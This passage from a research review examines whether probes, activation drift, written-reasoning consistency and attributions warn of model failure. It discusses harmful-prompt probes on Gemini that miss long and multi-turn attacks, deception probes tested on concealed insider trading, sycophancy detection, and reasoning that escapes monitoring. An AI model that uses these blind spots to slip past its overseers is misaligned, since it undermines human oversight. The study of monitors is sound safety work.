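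The second row of the table supports this account. That probe uses the same training method and linear score, but it computes a moving average along the text and keeps the highest value. It missed only 1.7 percent of the long attacks, so the information was still in the activations. But it also raised false alarms in three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which avoided most of the missed attacks and false alarms.

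The multi-turn result is harder to explain by novelty, because the training data included conversations of this type. The attacks start innocently and become malicious after several turns, so averaging may have diluted the signal here too. Kramár and colleagues also set the thresholds in a way that favoured misses, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

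Of the studies of probe failure, this one comes closest to showing that a probe can fail while the model's own ability survives. On the long attacks, the averaging probe missed nearly everything, while the prompted model missed 6 percent. But Gemini doesn't usually classify prompts, and the comparison doesn't show whether its ordinary answers to very long prompts had got worse, or whether the probe failed first. If a monitor built on the averaging probe raised no alert on a long prompt, that would be almost no evidence that the prompt was harmless.

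### Truth and grammar

Early truth probes failed on a much smaller change, the negation of a statement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail on negated statements. For example, a probe might have learned to associate "Paris" with "France". It would then correctly score "Paris is in France" as true, but it would also score "Paris is not in France" as true.

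Bajwa and Poesio do not report how the language models themselves handled the negated statements, so this case doesn't show whether the probe or the model fails first either. A model could easily answer questions about both sentences correctly while the probe confuses them. Bajwa and Poesio designed their own training data with this problem in mind. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false claim, and to detect it they included honest examples in which the user was right and the model agreed. These made up 29 percent of the honest examples. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them as sycophantic.

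Grammar probes have transferred better. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fitted mass-mean probes to 25 language models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used 40 sets of sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains an error. They trained a probe on each set and tested it on all 40, so a probe trained on verb agreement might be tested on errors in the use of "any" or "ever". They counted a probe as successful if it beat probes with shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points.

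Probes were more accurate when the training and test sentences involved the same grammatical phenomenon than when they involved different ones, by 6.6 percent at the end of the sentence and 14 percent at the word where the error appears. Accuracy is a better guide to transfer than the share of successful probes, which fell by only 2.2 percent on average at the end of the sentence, and by 4.1 percent at the error, when same-phenomenon tests were left out. These small drops make the probes seem to transfer better than they did, because same-phenomenon tests are a minority of the 1,600 combinations and removing them can't change the overall share much. If they were a tenth of the total, a fall of 2.2 points would mean that success was 22 points more common within a phenomenon than across phenomena.

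How well probes transferred between languages depended on the model. When Li and Kim trained probes on English and tested them on languages such as Russian and Chinese, the share of successes barely fell in two Llama models but fell sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Li and Kim also tested whether probes were detecting improbability instead of bad grammar, since ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual correlation. In the wildlife example, this would mean training on animals by day and empty photos by night. A probe that relied on probability should then have done no better than chance on ordinary sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

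Li and Kim measured the models' behaviour on the probes' test sentences, which the studies of essays and negation did not. They trained a probe on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets. They compared how often the probe gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher score with how often the model gave it the higher probability. The probe was up to 13.4 points worse than the model's probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. This comparison can't show whether the probe fails before the model, because that would require a decline in the model's behaviour. The sentences were new to the probe, but the study gives no evidence that they were a shift for the language models.

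### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer a possible way to find and remove spurious cues. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector h from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input:

$$h \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k.$$

Here f_k is the strength of feature k and d_k is its direction. People can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it. A probe that uses the f_k values has one weight per feature, so someone could notice that an animal probe gives a large weight to a "night" feature and remove that feature from the probe.

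A 2025 comparison suggests that using sparse autoencoder features does not by itself make a probe more robust. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on situations outside the training data, including one in which a model conceals insider trading. Logistic regression on the ordinary activations was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text, ahead of probes on sparse autoencoder features. The methods were about equally good at separating deceptive responses from honest ones. The study compared probes only with each other, so it can't show whether a probe declines before or after the model does.

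### Predicting errors before the answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly before the model starts writing. They labelled each training question by whether the model got it right. They measured the probes by AUC, which here is the chance that a probe scores a question the model will get right higher than one it will get wrong.

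One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, can reason at low, medium or high effort. The researchers took the most common of five answers to each maths question and trained a separate probe for each level of effort. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The method in the last row uses only the words of the question.

| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
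| AUC, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AUC, nonlinear probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AUC, words of the question | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The linear probe got worse at detecting wrong answers as the model improved, with its AUC falling from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. If scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and 10 percent of right answers trigger false alarms, the probe would catch about 42 percent of wrong answers at low effort and 22 percent at high effort. Wrong answers are also rarer at high effort, so the share of alarms that are correct would fall from about 40 percent to 16 percent.

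Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning changes the activations so that a straight line no longer separates successes from failures, although a nonlinear probe can still find most of the signal. The evidence that the nonlinear probe can do this is thin. The AUC is an average over three collections of questions, one of which has only 30 test questions, and the model at high effort got 28 of them right. Moving one of the two wrong answers from the bottom of the probe's ranking to the top would change that collection's AUC by 0.5. If the three collections count equally, the average would change by 0.17, more than the gap between 0.64 and 0.76.

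A larger test supports the decline but not the recovery. On 2,975 questions from school mathematics competitions, the probes predicted how often the model would succeed in five attempts. As effort rose from low to high, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the nonlinear one. It also fell from 0.42 to 0.25 for the predictor that used only the question's words. So part of the decline comes from the outcomes, which are probably harder to rank when the model gets most questions right. On programming problems, the linear probe's AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

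None of this is a test of early warning under distribution shift, because the questions stayed the same and each level of effort had its own probe. For such a test, researchers would fit the probe on familiar questions, keep it fixed, and average its predicted probabilities of success over each new batch:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i.$$

If the probe's average predicted success fell from 0.90 to 0.80, that would warn of a loss of accuracy before anyone had the correct answers. But the warning is only reliable if the probe still works on the data that make the model fail. A probe that had learned to associate short questions with success would still predict 0.90 on a new, harder kind of short question.

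Lugoloobi and colleagues say they did not test transfer between domains, such as from maths to code. They describe an earlier study by Cencerrado and colleagues, which tested whether a direction in the activations that separates right answers from wrong ones still works on new questions. The direction did well on factual questions but reached an AUC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on grade-school maths problems. An error probe may therefore carry over to some kinds of question and not others, and whoever uses it would have to know which in advance.

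### Hidden-state drift under image corruption

One can also monitor activations without a probe by measuring how far they have moved. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, gave an image transformer clean photos and damaged copies of them, using 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. For layer l, with h_l(x) for the activations on clean photo x and x′ for its damaged copy, they computed the relative drift over N photos:

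$$\delta_l = \frac{\frac1N\sum_i \lVert h_l(x_i') - h_l(x_i)\rVert}{\frac1N\sum_i \lVert h_l(x_i)\rVert}.$$

They then averaged δ over the layers to get one drift score for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and compared these scores with the error rates on the same photos.

Drift and error could correlate strongly just because heavier damage raises both. Sabour and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting the average drift and average error at each severity. If drift at severity 3 averages 0.40 and error averages 30 percent, a corruption with drift of 0.50 and error of 38 percent counts as +0.10 and +8 percentage points. The remaining correlation shows whether corruptions that cause more drift than others at the same severity also cause more errors.

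| Photos | Correlation of drift and error | After removing severity | 95% interval after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.39 to 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.77 |

After the adjustment, drift is still linked to error, but with wide uncertainty. It accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in error on CIFAR-100 and 28 percent on ImageNet.

The adjustment is also weaker than it looks, because severity levels aren't matched across corruptions. At level 5, the heaviest, the network classified CIFAR-100 images correctly 42 percent of the time under Gaussian noise and about 80 percent under snow. If Gaussian noise is a stronger disturbance than snow at that level, it will cause more drift and more errors, and subtracting the level's average won't remove the difference.

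Part of the drift should have no effect on the answer. In the final layer, a class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so moving them by Δ changes the score by

$$w\cdot(h+\Delta) - w\cdot h = w\cdot\Delta.$$

A large movement perpendicular to w doesn't change the score, but the drift measure still includes all of it. A small movement adds little to the drift measure, even in a harmful direction.

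Some evidence suggests that the drift contributes to the errors. Sabour and colleagues added small corrections to the frozen network and trained them to bring the activations on damaged photos back towards those on the clean ones. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the heaviest severity rose from 61.6 to 78.2 percent, with the corruption being tested left out of training. But the gain can't be credited to the activations alone, because the training also pulled the network's outputs towards their clean values, and the method adjusted the strength of the corrections on the test photos to make predictions more certain.

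The study did not measure whether drift begins before errors do. Its correlations show that conditions with more drift tend to have more errors, but they would be about the same whether drift began slightly before the errors, slightly after them or at the same moment. The correlations also describe averages over thousands of photos, not the risk of error on a single photo.

The drift measure requires a clean copy of every damaged photo, which a camera in the field can't supply. Sabour and colleagues also computed two features from a single photo's activations. One compares the average distance between neighbouring layers with the distance from the first layer to the last. Both features separated clean photos from damaged ones more clearly as severity rose. A monitor could compare the distribution of these features in new photos with their distribution in last season's photos. But the published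 link with error is for the drift measure, and it remains to be tested whether the single-photo features track errors equally well.

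## Does written reasoning become inconsistent before answers go wrong?

Written reasoning did not become inconsistent before answers went wrong in the one experiment that followed both through long conversations. The answers went from mostly right to almost always wrong, while the reasoning stayed about as coherent as before and repeated replies became more alike. When researchers add noise to prompts, reasoning and accuracy both get slightly worse, but nobody has measured which declines first.

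### What "consistent" can mean

Suppose a language model tracks the crates in a warehouse that held 40, received 25 and sent out 10. It should report 55, but it leaves out the delivery and writes: "There were 40 crates. Then 10 were sent out. That leaves 30."

One check is agreement: ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If answer j comes up with probability pⱼ, two independent samples agree with probability

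$$A = \sum_j p_j^2 .$$

If the model answers 30 in 90 percent of samples and gives varied answers in the rest, agreement A is about 0.81. It would be the same if the common answer were 55. So agreement indicates accuracy only when a model's mistakes differ from one another.

Another check is coherence, which means that neighbouring steps don't contradict each other. The three sentences about the crates are coherent. A third check is wording similarity, or how closely the repeated replies match in wording. All three can serve as alarms because none requires knowing the correct answer.

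Whether the written steps cause the answer is a separate question, and reading the steps can't settle it. Researchers test it by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

Şenol, whose criteria for an early warning came up earlier, measured agreement, coherence and wording similarity in conversations. For coherence, a second model estimates the probability that each step contradicts the one before. With n steps s₁ to sₙ, the score is

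$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} P(s_{i+1}\text{ contradicts } s_i).$$

Şenol measured wording similarity with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their representations in a language model, so close synonyms count as nearly the same.

### Short conversations

The first of Şenol's two studies used 48 school maths problems, each split into pieces that the user revealed one per turn over four to nine turns. The model saw the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, in one condition and only the user's messages in the other. The table shows how often each model solved the problem at the last turn.

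| Model | Without its earlier replies | With its earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 69% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 96% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 6% |

The drop was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama-4 Scout. Mistral-7B often failed visibly, by still asking for more information after the user had supplied everything.

Most of these problems have no definite answer until the last piece of information arrives, so accuracy can't be measured earlier, and a warning from the reasoning would be especially useful. Şenol tested whether agreement, coherence or wording similarity in the earlier turns predicted failure at the end, after adjusting for the model, the turn, the amount of information revealed and the length of the conversation. The correlations with failure were −0.05 for agreement, 0.02 for coherence and −0.02 for wording similarity.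 Agreement can only be measured when at least two replies contain an answer, which left only 29 of the 48 problems, so a weak link is still possible.

Şenol also compared the two conditions directly by counting the turns at which the model was ready to answer without its old replies but not with them. This count predicted modestly well which conversations would end with the model still waiting for information (AUC 0.63). The gap at the last turn before the end was a better predictor by itself (AUC 0.67), so the count mostly reflected a delay that was already there.

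### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

The second study used conversations of 100 turns about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. At each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked a question. A program worked out the right answer. Şenol chose the difficulty separately for each model so that questions were neither trivial nor hopeless, and ran 30 conversations per model. Some conversations stayed easy, some stayed hard, and the rest changed difficulty at scheduled turns.

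For comparison, the models also went through the same conversations but received only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript.

| Model | Accuracy, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100 with the correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

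Harder questions don't explain the collapse. In the conversations that stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10 to 14 percent with the transcript and 82 to 86 percent with the summary.

The next table sets GPT-4o-mini's accuracy beside the three measures of its reasoning.

| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement | 0.79 | 0.64 |
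| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Wording similarity | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Agreement fell slowly, and only after most of the accuracy was lost. Between turns 6 and 15, agreement rose while accuracy halved. Of the four possible outcomes, this is the one in which behaviour fails first.

The late agreement score also shows that the model often repeated the same mistake. If each sample is right 8 percent of the time, both samples can be right in at most 8 percent of pairs. But 64 percent of pairs agreed, so in at least 56 percent of pairs the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

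### How a model can reason coherently from a wrong state

In one arithmetic example from *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the start of a solution containing the error 42 + 14 = 54, instead of 56. The model subtracted half of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, without mentioning the error. Every step it wrote follows from the one before, so a contradiction detector that checked only the model's part would find no contradiction.

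In a long conversation, the model can introduce the false sum itself. Its wrong replies stay in the transcript without being marked as wrong, and later replies can build on them. If a model corrupts its running total in one turn out of ten and never repairs it, the total is still right after 20 turns only 12 percent of the time, even though each turn looks competent on its own.

Repeated sampling doesn't help much here because every sample starts from the same transcript, including the mistakes accumulated in it. Only the latest reply varies, so the samples can agree on a wrong answer.

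The real models could have reread the user's messages, which were all still in the transcript, so copying their own mistakes was probably not the only cause of their errors. They may also have lost track of facts in a very long text. Şenol's comparison can't separate these causes, because the summary shortened the input, removed the old replies and supplied the correct state all at once.

The coherence score is also rather crude. It started at 0.54, meaning the detector's average estimate of the chance of a contradiction was 46 percent while most answers were still right. The detector may mistake updated totals for contradictions. "Warehouse B holds 40 crates" followed by "Warehouse B holds 65 crates" looks like a contradiction, but the second sentence may describe the stock after a delivery. If such false readings dominate the score, real incoherence would barely change it. A better measure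 might fall sooner, but if the models were reasoning soundly from wrong totals, there was little incoherence to detect.

Rising wording similarity might work as an alarm instead, but only if it rises less in long conversations that go well, and nobody knows whether it does. It started at 0.94 and rose two thirds of the way to 1, but Şenol collected the repeated replies only with the full transcript.

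### What the calibrated detectors caught

The early collapse makes any alarm hard to calibrate. Accuracy was already falling in the first few turns, even in the conversations meant to be stable, so there was no normal period to compare with. When Şenol used those conversations to set thresholds, most versions of the accuracy alarm could not keep false alarms down to 5 percent. Alarms on the other measures caught at most 11 percent of the scheduled changes in difficulty.

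With the correct summaries, accuracy stayed high until the questions became harder, which allowed a cleaner test. Only coherence, of the three reasoning measures, was available for this test. The table shows results for the fixed-baseline detector described earlier, which Şenol designed after the main tests had failed. Its thresholds come from GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Changes caught by the accuracy alarm | Changes caught by the coherence alarm | False coherence alarms | Coherence first, when both went off | Median delay of coherence behind accuracy |
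|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 5 | −1 turn |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 2 | 27 turns |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 7 | 10 turns |

The coherence alarm missed two thirds of the changes and was usually late when it did go off. It had a small lead for GPT-4o-mini but not for the other models, so it fails the requirement that a warning work for more than one model.

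Coherence does provide some information, though. A simpler coherence rule raised an alarm in 16 of 18 changing conversations with Gemma and in 3 of 12 stable ones. With Llama, it did so in 11 of 18 and 6 of 12, hardly better than chance. So Gemma's written reasoning did change when the questions got harder, but false alarms in a quarter of stable conversations are too many for a monitor.

This test also gave the reasoning little chance to fail first. The questions became harder at a single turn, and accuracy fell with them, so there was no stretch in which the reasoning could deteriorate while the answers held. It resembles the sudden collapse that Szandala and Raczkowski used as a control, where they expected no lead. Raising the difficulty a little at every turn would be fairer. (Pooling helped, as the bound on the smallest detectable drop predicts. When Şenol pooled six conversations,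 the accuracy alarm caught all three kinds of change in both Llama and Gemma.)

Şenol also replayed the short maths conversations as a stream. Partway through, the stream switched from conversations that omitted the model's earlier replies to ones that kept them. No detector caught more than 7 percent of the switches. In some models, coherence and wording similarity rose as accuracy fell.

The models tested are small or old by late-2026 standards, so these results may not hold for current models, which may not collapse by turn 20. Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, could not be included because it was still too accurate at the hardest difficulty Şenol had prepared. In the long conversations, the data on agreement and wording similarity were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. All the tasks had exact answers, and most of the detector tests were exploratory.

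Two other signals have not been tested on these conversations: the uncertainty in the model's next-word probabilities, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy would probably miss the same errors that agreement misses if the samples shared one faulty transcript. Şenol suggests asking the question again without the history, or with a correct summary, and comparing the new answer with the original. That looks more promising because the new answer wouldn't depend on the old mistakes.

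### Noisy prompts

Unlike long conversations, which change what the model has to keep track of, typos and stray spaces change how a question looks without changing the task. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos or extra spaces to multiple-choice questions, or deleted common words such as "the", and had Claude Opus 4.5 reason through the questions in writing. GPT-5 scored the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 100.

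Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 90.6 percent. The average mark fell from 89 by either 2.15 or 2.61 points (the paper gives both figures). Writing out the reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

The two drops look like one event, especially as GPT-5 saw the correct answer while it marked. The researchers removed the model's final answer from the text and told GPT-5 to ignore whether it was right, but reasoning that leads to the wrong option is easy to spot. Suppose the noise changed nothing except how many answers were right, and that the average marks for right and wrong answers, Q_right and Q_wrong, stayed the same. The average mark would then fall by

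$$\Delta Q = 0.024 \times (Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Extra wrong answers alone could explain the fall of 2.15 points only if reasoning behind wrong answers scored 90 points lower than reasoning behind right ones, which is almost the whole scale. With a more believable gap of 40 points, they explain about 1 point. The rest must come from lower scores within the right answers, the wrong answers, or both. Since nine in ten answers were still right, it probably comes from reasoning that got worse but still led to the right answer.

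An early warning would need cases like these, but Romanou and colleagues did not increase the noise step by step in this part of the study, so it can't show whether the reasoning or the answers got worse first. A fall of 2 points in 100 would also be hard to notice in a small batch of answers. And GPT-5 may have lowered the score only because the model discussed a misspelt word in its reasoning.

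Agreement between answers looks more useful when the prompts differ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, put each question to four models in many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. On competition maths, the least accurate model was right 14 percent of the time and had a variation score of 0.475, while the most accurate was right 77 percent of the time and had a score of 0.097. Some of this link is automatic, because right answers always agree. Still, varying the prompt gives wrong answers more chance to differ than sampling repeatedly from one transcript does. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that variation rises before one model's accuracy falls.

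Wang and colleagues also argue that longer reasoning dampens noise in the question but never removes it. They treat reasoning as a chain of steps, each of which depends on the previous step and on the question. If δ is the noise in the question and εₖ the resulting error after step k, they assume

$$\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert \le \gamma\lVert\varepsilon_{k-1}\rVert + C\lVert\delta\rVert, \qquad \gamma < 1.$$

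The factor γ shrinks the old error, and C measures how much new error enters because the model consults the noisy question again. Over many steps the bound settles at C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), so it never reaches zero. But the theorem doesn't show that extra steps dampen the error. The first step starts from the question alone, so its error is at most C‖δ‖, which is below the final level. With γ = 0.5, C = 1 and noise of size 1, the bound rises with every step, from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and on towards 2. Wang and colleagues report that their experiments agree with the dampening claim, and it may be true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

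### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

Nobody knows exactly what ordinary language models have seen in training, so Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the string after each one.

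| Test puzzles | Steps and answer entirely right | Text similarity to the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 100% | 1.00 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.69 |
| One unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0.45 |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% | 0.29 |

Exact correctness collapses at the first shift, while similarity falls gradually. Both columns score the same text, so the gap reflects a difference between the two measures, not between reasoning and answers. A single wrong letter fails the exact test. If a solution had 16 letters and each had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, only 19 percent of solutions would be entirely right. Zhao and colleagues also added noise to the prompts and found that performance fell as the noise grew, with inserted symbols reducing it the most.

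They then scored the steps and the answers separately. The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN whichever comes first. Some models had learned only one order and were tested on the other. They got the final string right but the middle string wrong every time. For instance, when the puzzle asked for the move first, a model trained to change the letters first wrote NCCYR as the middle string instead of PPLEA, but still finished with CCYRN.

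Other models had to apply one operation twice after learning every other combination of operations. They almost never got the final string right, although they always got the intermediate string right.

A monitor that checked the written steps would have raised a false alarm on every puzzle in the first case and missed nearly every failure in the second. Such a perfect split between steps and answers is unlikely in real tasks, which are messier than these strings, but the two cases show that the steps don't always fail first. Which fails first depends on which part of the task still resembles the training data.

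Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Catch Me If You Can* that the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, changes when questions are perturbed, even though its answers hold up. They shuffled words, added distractions or rephrased 999 questions, and the reasoning before and after shared only about a third of its words. Their overall robustness score stayed near 0.73.

The answer scores held steady mainly because they were already too low to fall much. The abstract reports accuracy above 70 percent, but in the results only 1.1 percent of answers exactly matched the correct one, even before any perturbation. The robustness score gives 0.6 points to any model whose scores don't fall, however low they started, and this accounts for most of the 0.73. The word overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs on the same unaltered question would share. These results are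 weak evidence that reasoning fails before answers do.

### Do the written steps cause the answer?

If the written steps have no influence on the answer, errors in them are a poor guide to errors in the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) tested for this influence in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

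| Model | Questions | Accuracy beforehand | Planted mistakes followed by a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| | Knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| | Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| | Knowledge | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| | Hard reasoning | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Knowledge | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| | School maths | 38.5% | 5.1% |
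| | Hard reasoning | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Within each model, the mistakes did more damage on the questions it found harder. DeepSeek fits this pattern, although Jia and Mu treat it as a partial exception because the mistakes mattered less on knowledge questions than on school maths. DeepSeek was also more accurate on the knowledge questions. It differs from the other models in how rarely it followed mistakes at all, which Jia and Mu attribute to training that taught it to check its own work.

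The mistakes were wrong numbers in the maths and false statements in the other collections, but comparisons using the same kinds of mistake give the same result. Wrong numbers misled Gemma in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths and 64.5 percent on harder arithmetic. Across 29 knowledge subjects with the same format and kinds of mistake, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in "global facts".

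The rates for hard reasoning are probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers wrong. In a random sample that people checked, mistakes led to wrong answers in 24 percent of hard-reasoning cases rather than 44 percent. That is still above the 15 percent for knowledge and 0 percent for school maths.

The trend has two possible explanations. A model may solve easy problems internally, so that the written steps don't affect its answer, but rely on those steps for hard problems. Or the right answer to a hard question may be only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so that almost any disturbance changes the model's answer, as with the two similar sparrows in the bird photos. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted words, which favours the first explanation, though both could be true.

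Their experiment varies difficulty and not distribution shift. But a shift that makes questions harder for a model should have a similar effect. The written steps would then have more influence on the answer just as accuracy falls. In that limited sense the reasoning would become more faithful as the model got worse, the opposite of what one might expect. (The test shows only that the steps affect the answer. It doesn't show that they describe everything the model computes.)

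On school maths, Gemma gave about one wrong answer for every 25 planted mistakes, so a monitor that predicted a wrong answer at each flawed step would nearly always be wrong. On hard reasoning, Gemma gave one for every two or three, so the monitor would be right far more often. However, the flawed step and the wrong answer come in the same reply. Someone reading the steps as they appeared could stop that reply, but would get little warning that the model's overall accuracy was about to fall. A model's own mistakes may also be subtler than planted ones, and harder for both the model and the monitor to catch.

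Larger models are better at recovering from errors. Aravindan and Kejriwal, who planted the false sum about the buttons, tested 13 models on 100 school maths problems for each type of edit. They edited partial solutions from the dataset, not the models' own reasoning. A false sum lowered accuracy by 25 to 58 points in the five smallest models and by at most 8 points in the other eight. Gemini 3 Flash called one false sum a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large said it would review the solution for mistakes, recalculated everything and got the right answer, but never identified the error.

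Other edits did less harm. Skipped steps lowered scores by an average of 2 points, and irrelevant additions by less than half a point. Changing the units midway lowered scores by 9 points, but many questions didn't specify a unit, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been the right amount in seconds.

A model may keep its answer after its reasoning is edited because the edit was too weak, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, checked edited reasoning from an earlier study that covered four question collections. More than half of the edits gave the model little or no reason to change its answer. In one example about wearing sandals in snow, the edited step says that snow is warm, but the next step still says that the sandals will leave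 your feet cold and wet. Jia and Mu avoided this problem by deleting the later steps.

Le and colleagues then compared edits of equal strength to the question and to the reasoning. The strongest edits to the question changed 84 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers to school science questions, while the strongest edits to the reasoning changed 29 percent. Edits that should have made no difference often changed more than a fifth of the answers when made to the question, but almost none when made to the reasoning. The four models tested were all small and usually depended more on the question than on their own written steps. A shift in the questions can therefore affect the answer directly, rather than through the written reasoning.

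That route may matter more in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (a different group from the one above) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, more of its errors can arise in steps that can't be checked by reading the text.

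## Can explanations on familiar data foretell failure on unfamiliar data?

Explanations on familiar data can predict failure on unfamiliar data if someone already suspects which cue or rule the model has learned. People without such a suspicion mostly miss the cue or rule, though automated searches have begun to find some cues without being told what to look for. Attempts to predict failure from the geometry of a model's activations have had mixed results.

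Such a warning would come before any shifted data arrives, earlier than the warnings in the experiments above. But it would show only that the model depends on something that may not last, not when the model would fail.

### A cue that works until the data change

Suppose one wildlife camera overlooks a badger sett, with a fence post in view. Nearly all the badger photos in the training data come from this camera, and it photographs little else. Write a for the badger's own features and t for the post, each 1 if present and 0 if not. Training might then produce the score

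$$z = 2a + 6t - 4,$$

with "badger" as the answer whenever z exceeds 0. A badger beside the post scores 4, and a photo with neither scores −4, so the classifier does well on familiar cameras. On a new camera with no post, a badger scores −2 and the classifier misses it. But the attributions could have warned of this beforehand. In the familiar badger photos, the post already gets 6 of the 8 points that the two cues contribute.

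In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Test data often contain the same cues (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026), so test accuracy stays high.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, deliberately caused such failures. They trained classifiers to distinguish five kinds of sound, using clips in which one kind always came with an irrelevant second sound. The table shows the average of two recall rates, one for the target sound and one for everything else, so guessing scores 0.5.

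| Target sound and cue | Tested with the cue | Tested without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid, with female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Bird, with wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, with male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Applause, with laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog, with a clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

The liquid classifier would have passed an ordinary test. On clips like its training data, it scored slightly higher than the 0.829 that a classifier trained without the cue scored on clips like its own training data. The clips of other sounds were the same in both tests, so the whole drop of 0.268 comes from the liquid clips. Recall on those must have fallen by twice as much, about 54 percentage points.

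The dog classifier did not learn the clock as a shortcut, so finding a cue in the data doesn't prove that the model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found the same with text in *UNMASK*. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might correlate with the labels in a collection of sentence pairs, such as the word "never", which often appears when the second sentence contradicts the first. They then edited the patterns out while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifiers' predictions changed. Nine of the ten patterns tested influenced BERT, but only six influenced the similar model RoBERTa.

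### Explanation drift during training

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, looked for a sign of trouble while the model was still learning. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, Dhayalkar computed the attributions for the same 500 validation texts and compared their order with that of the previous epoch. With E_t(x) for the sizes of the word attributions in text x after epoch t, ρ for rank correlation and P for the set of texts, the drift is

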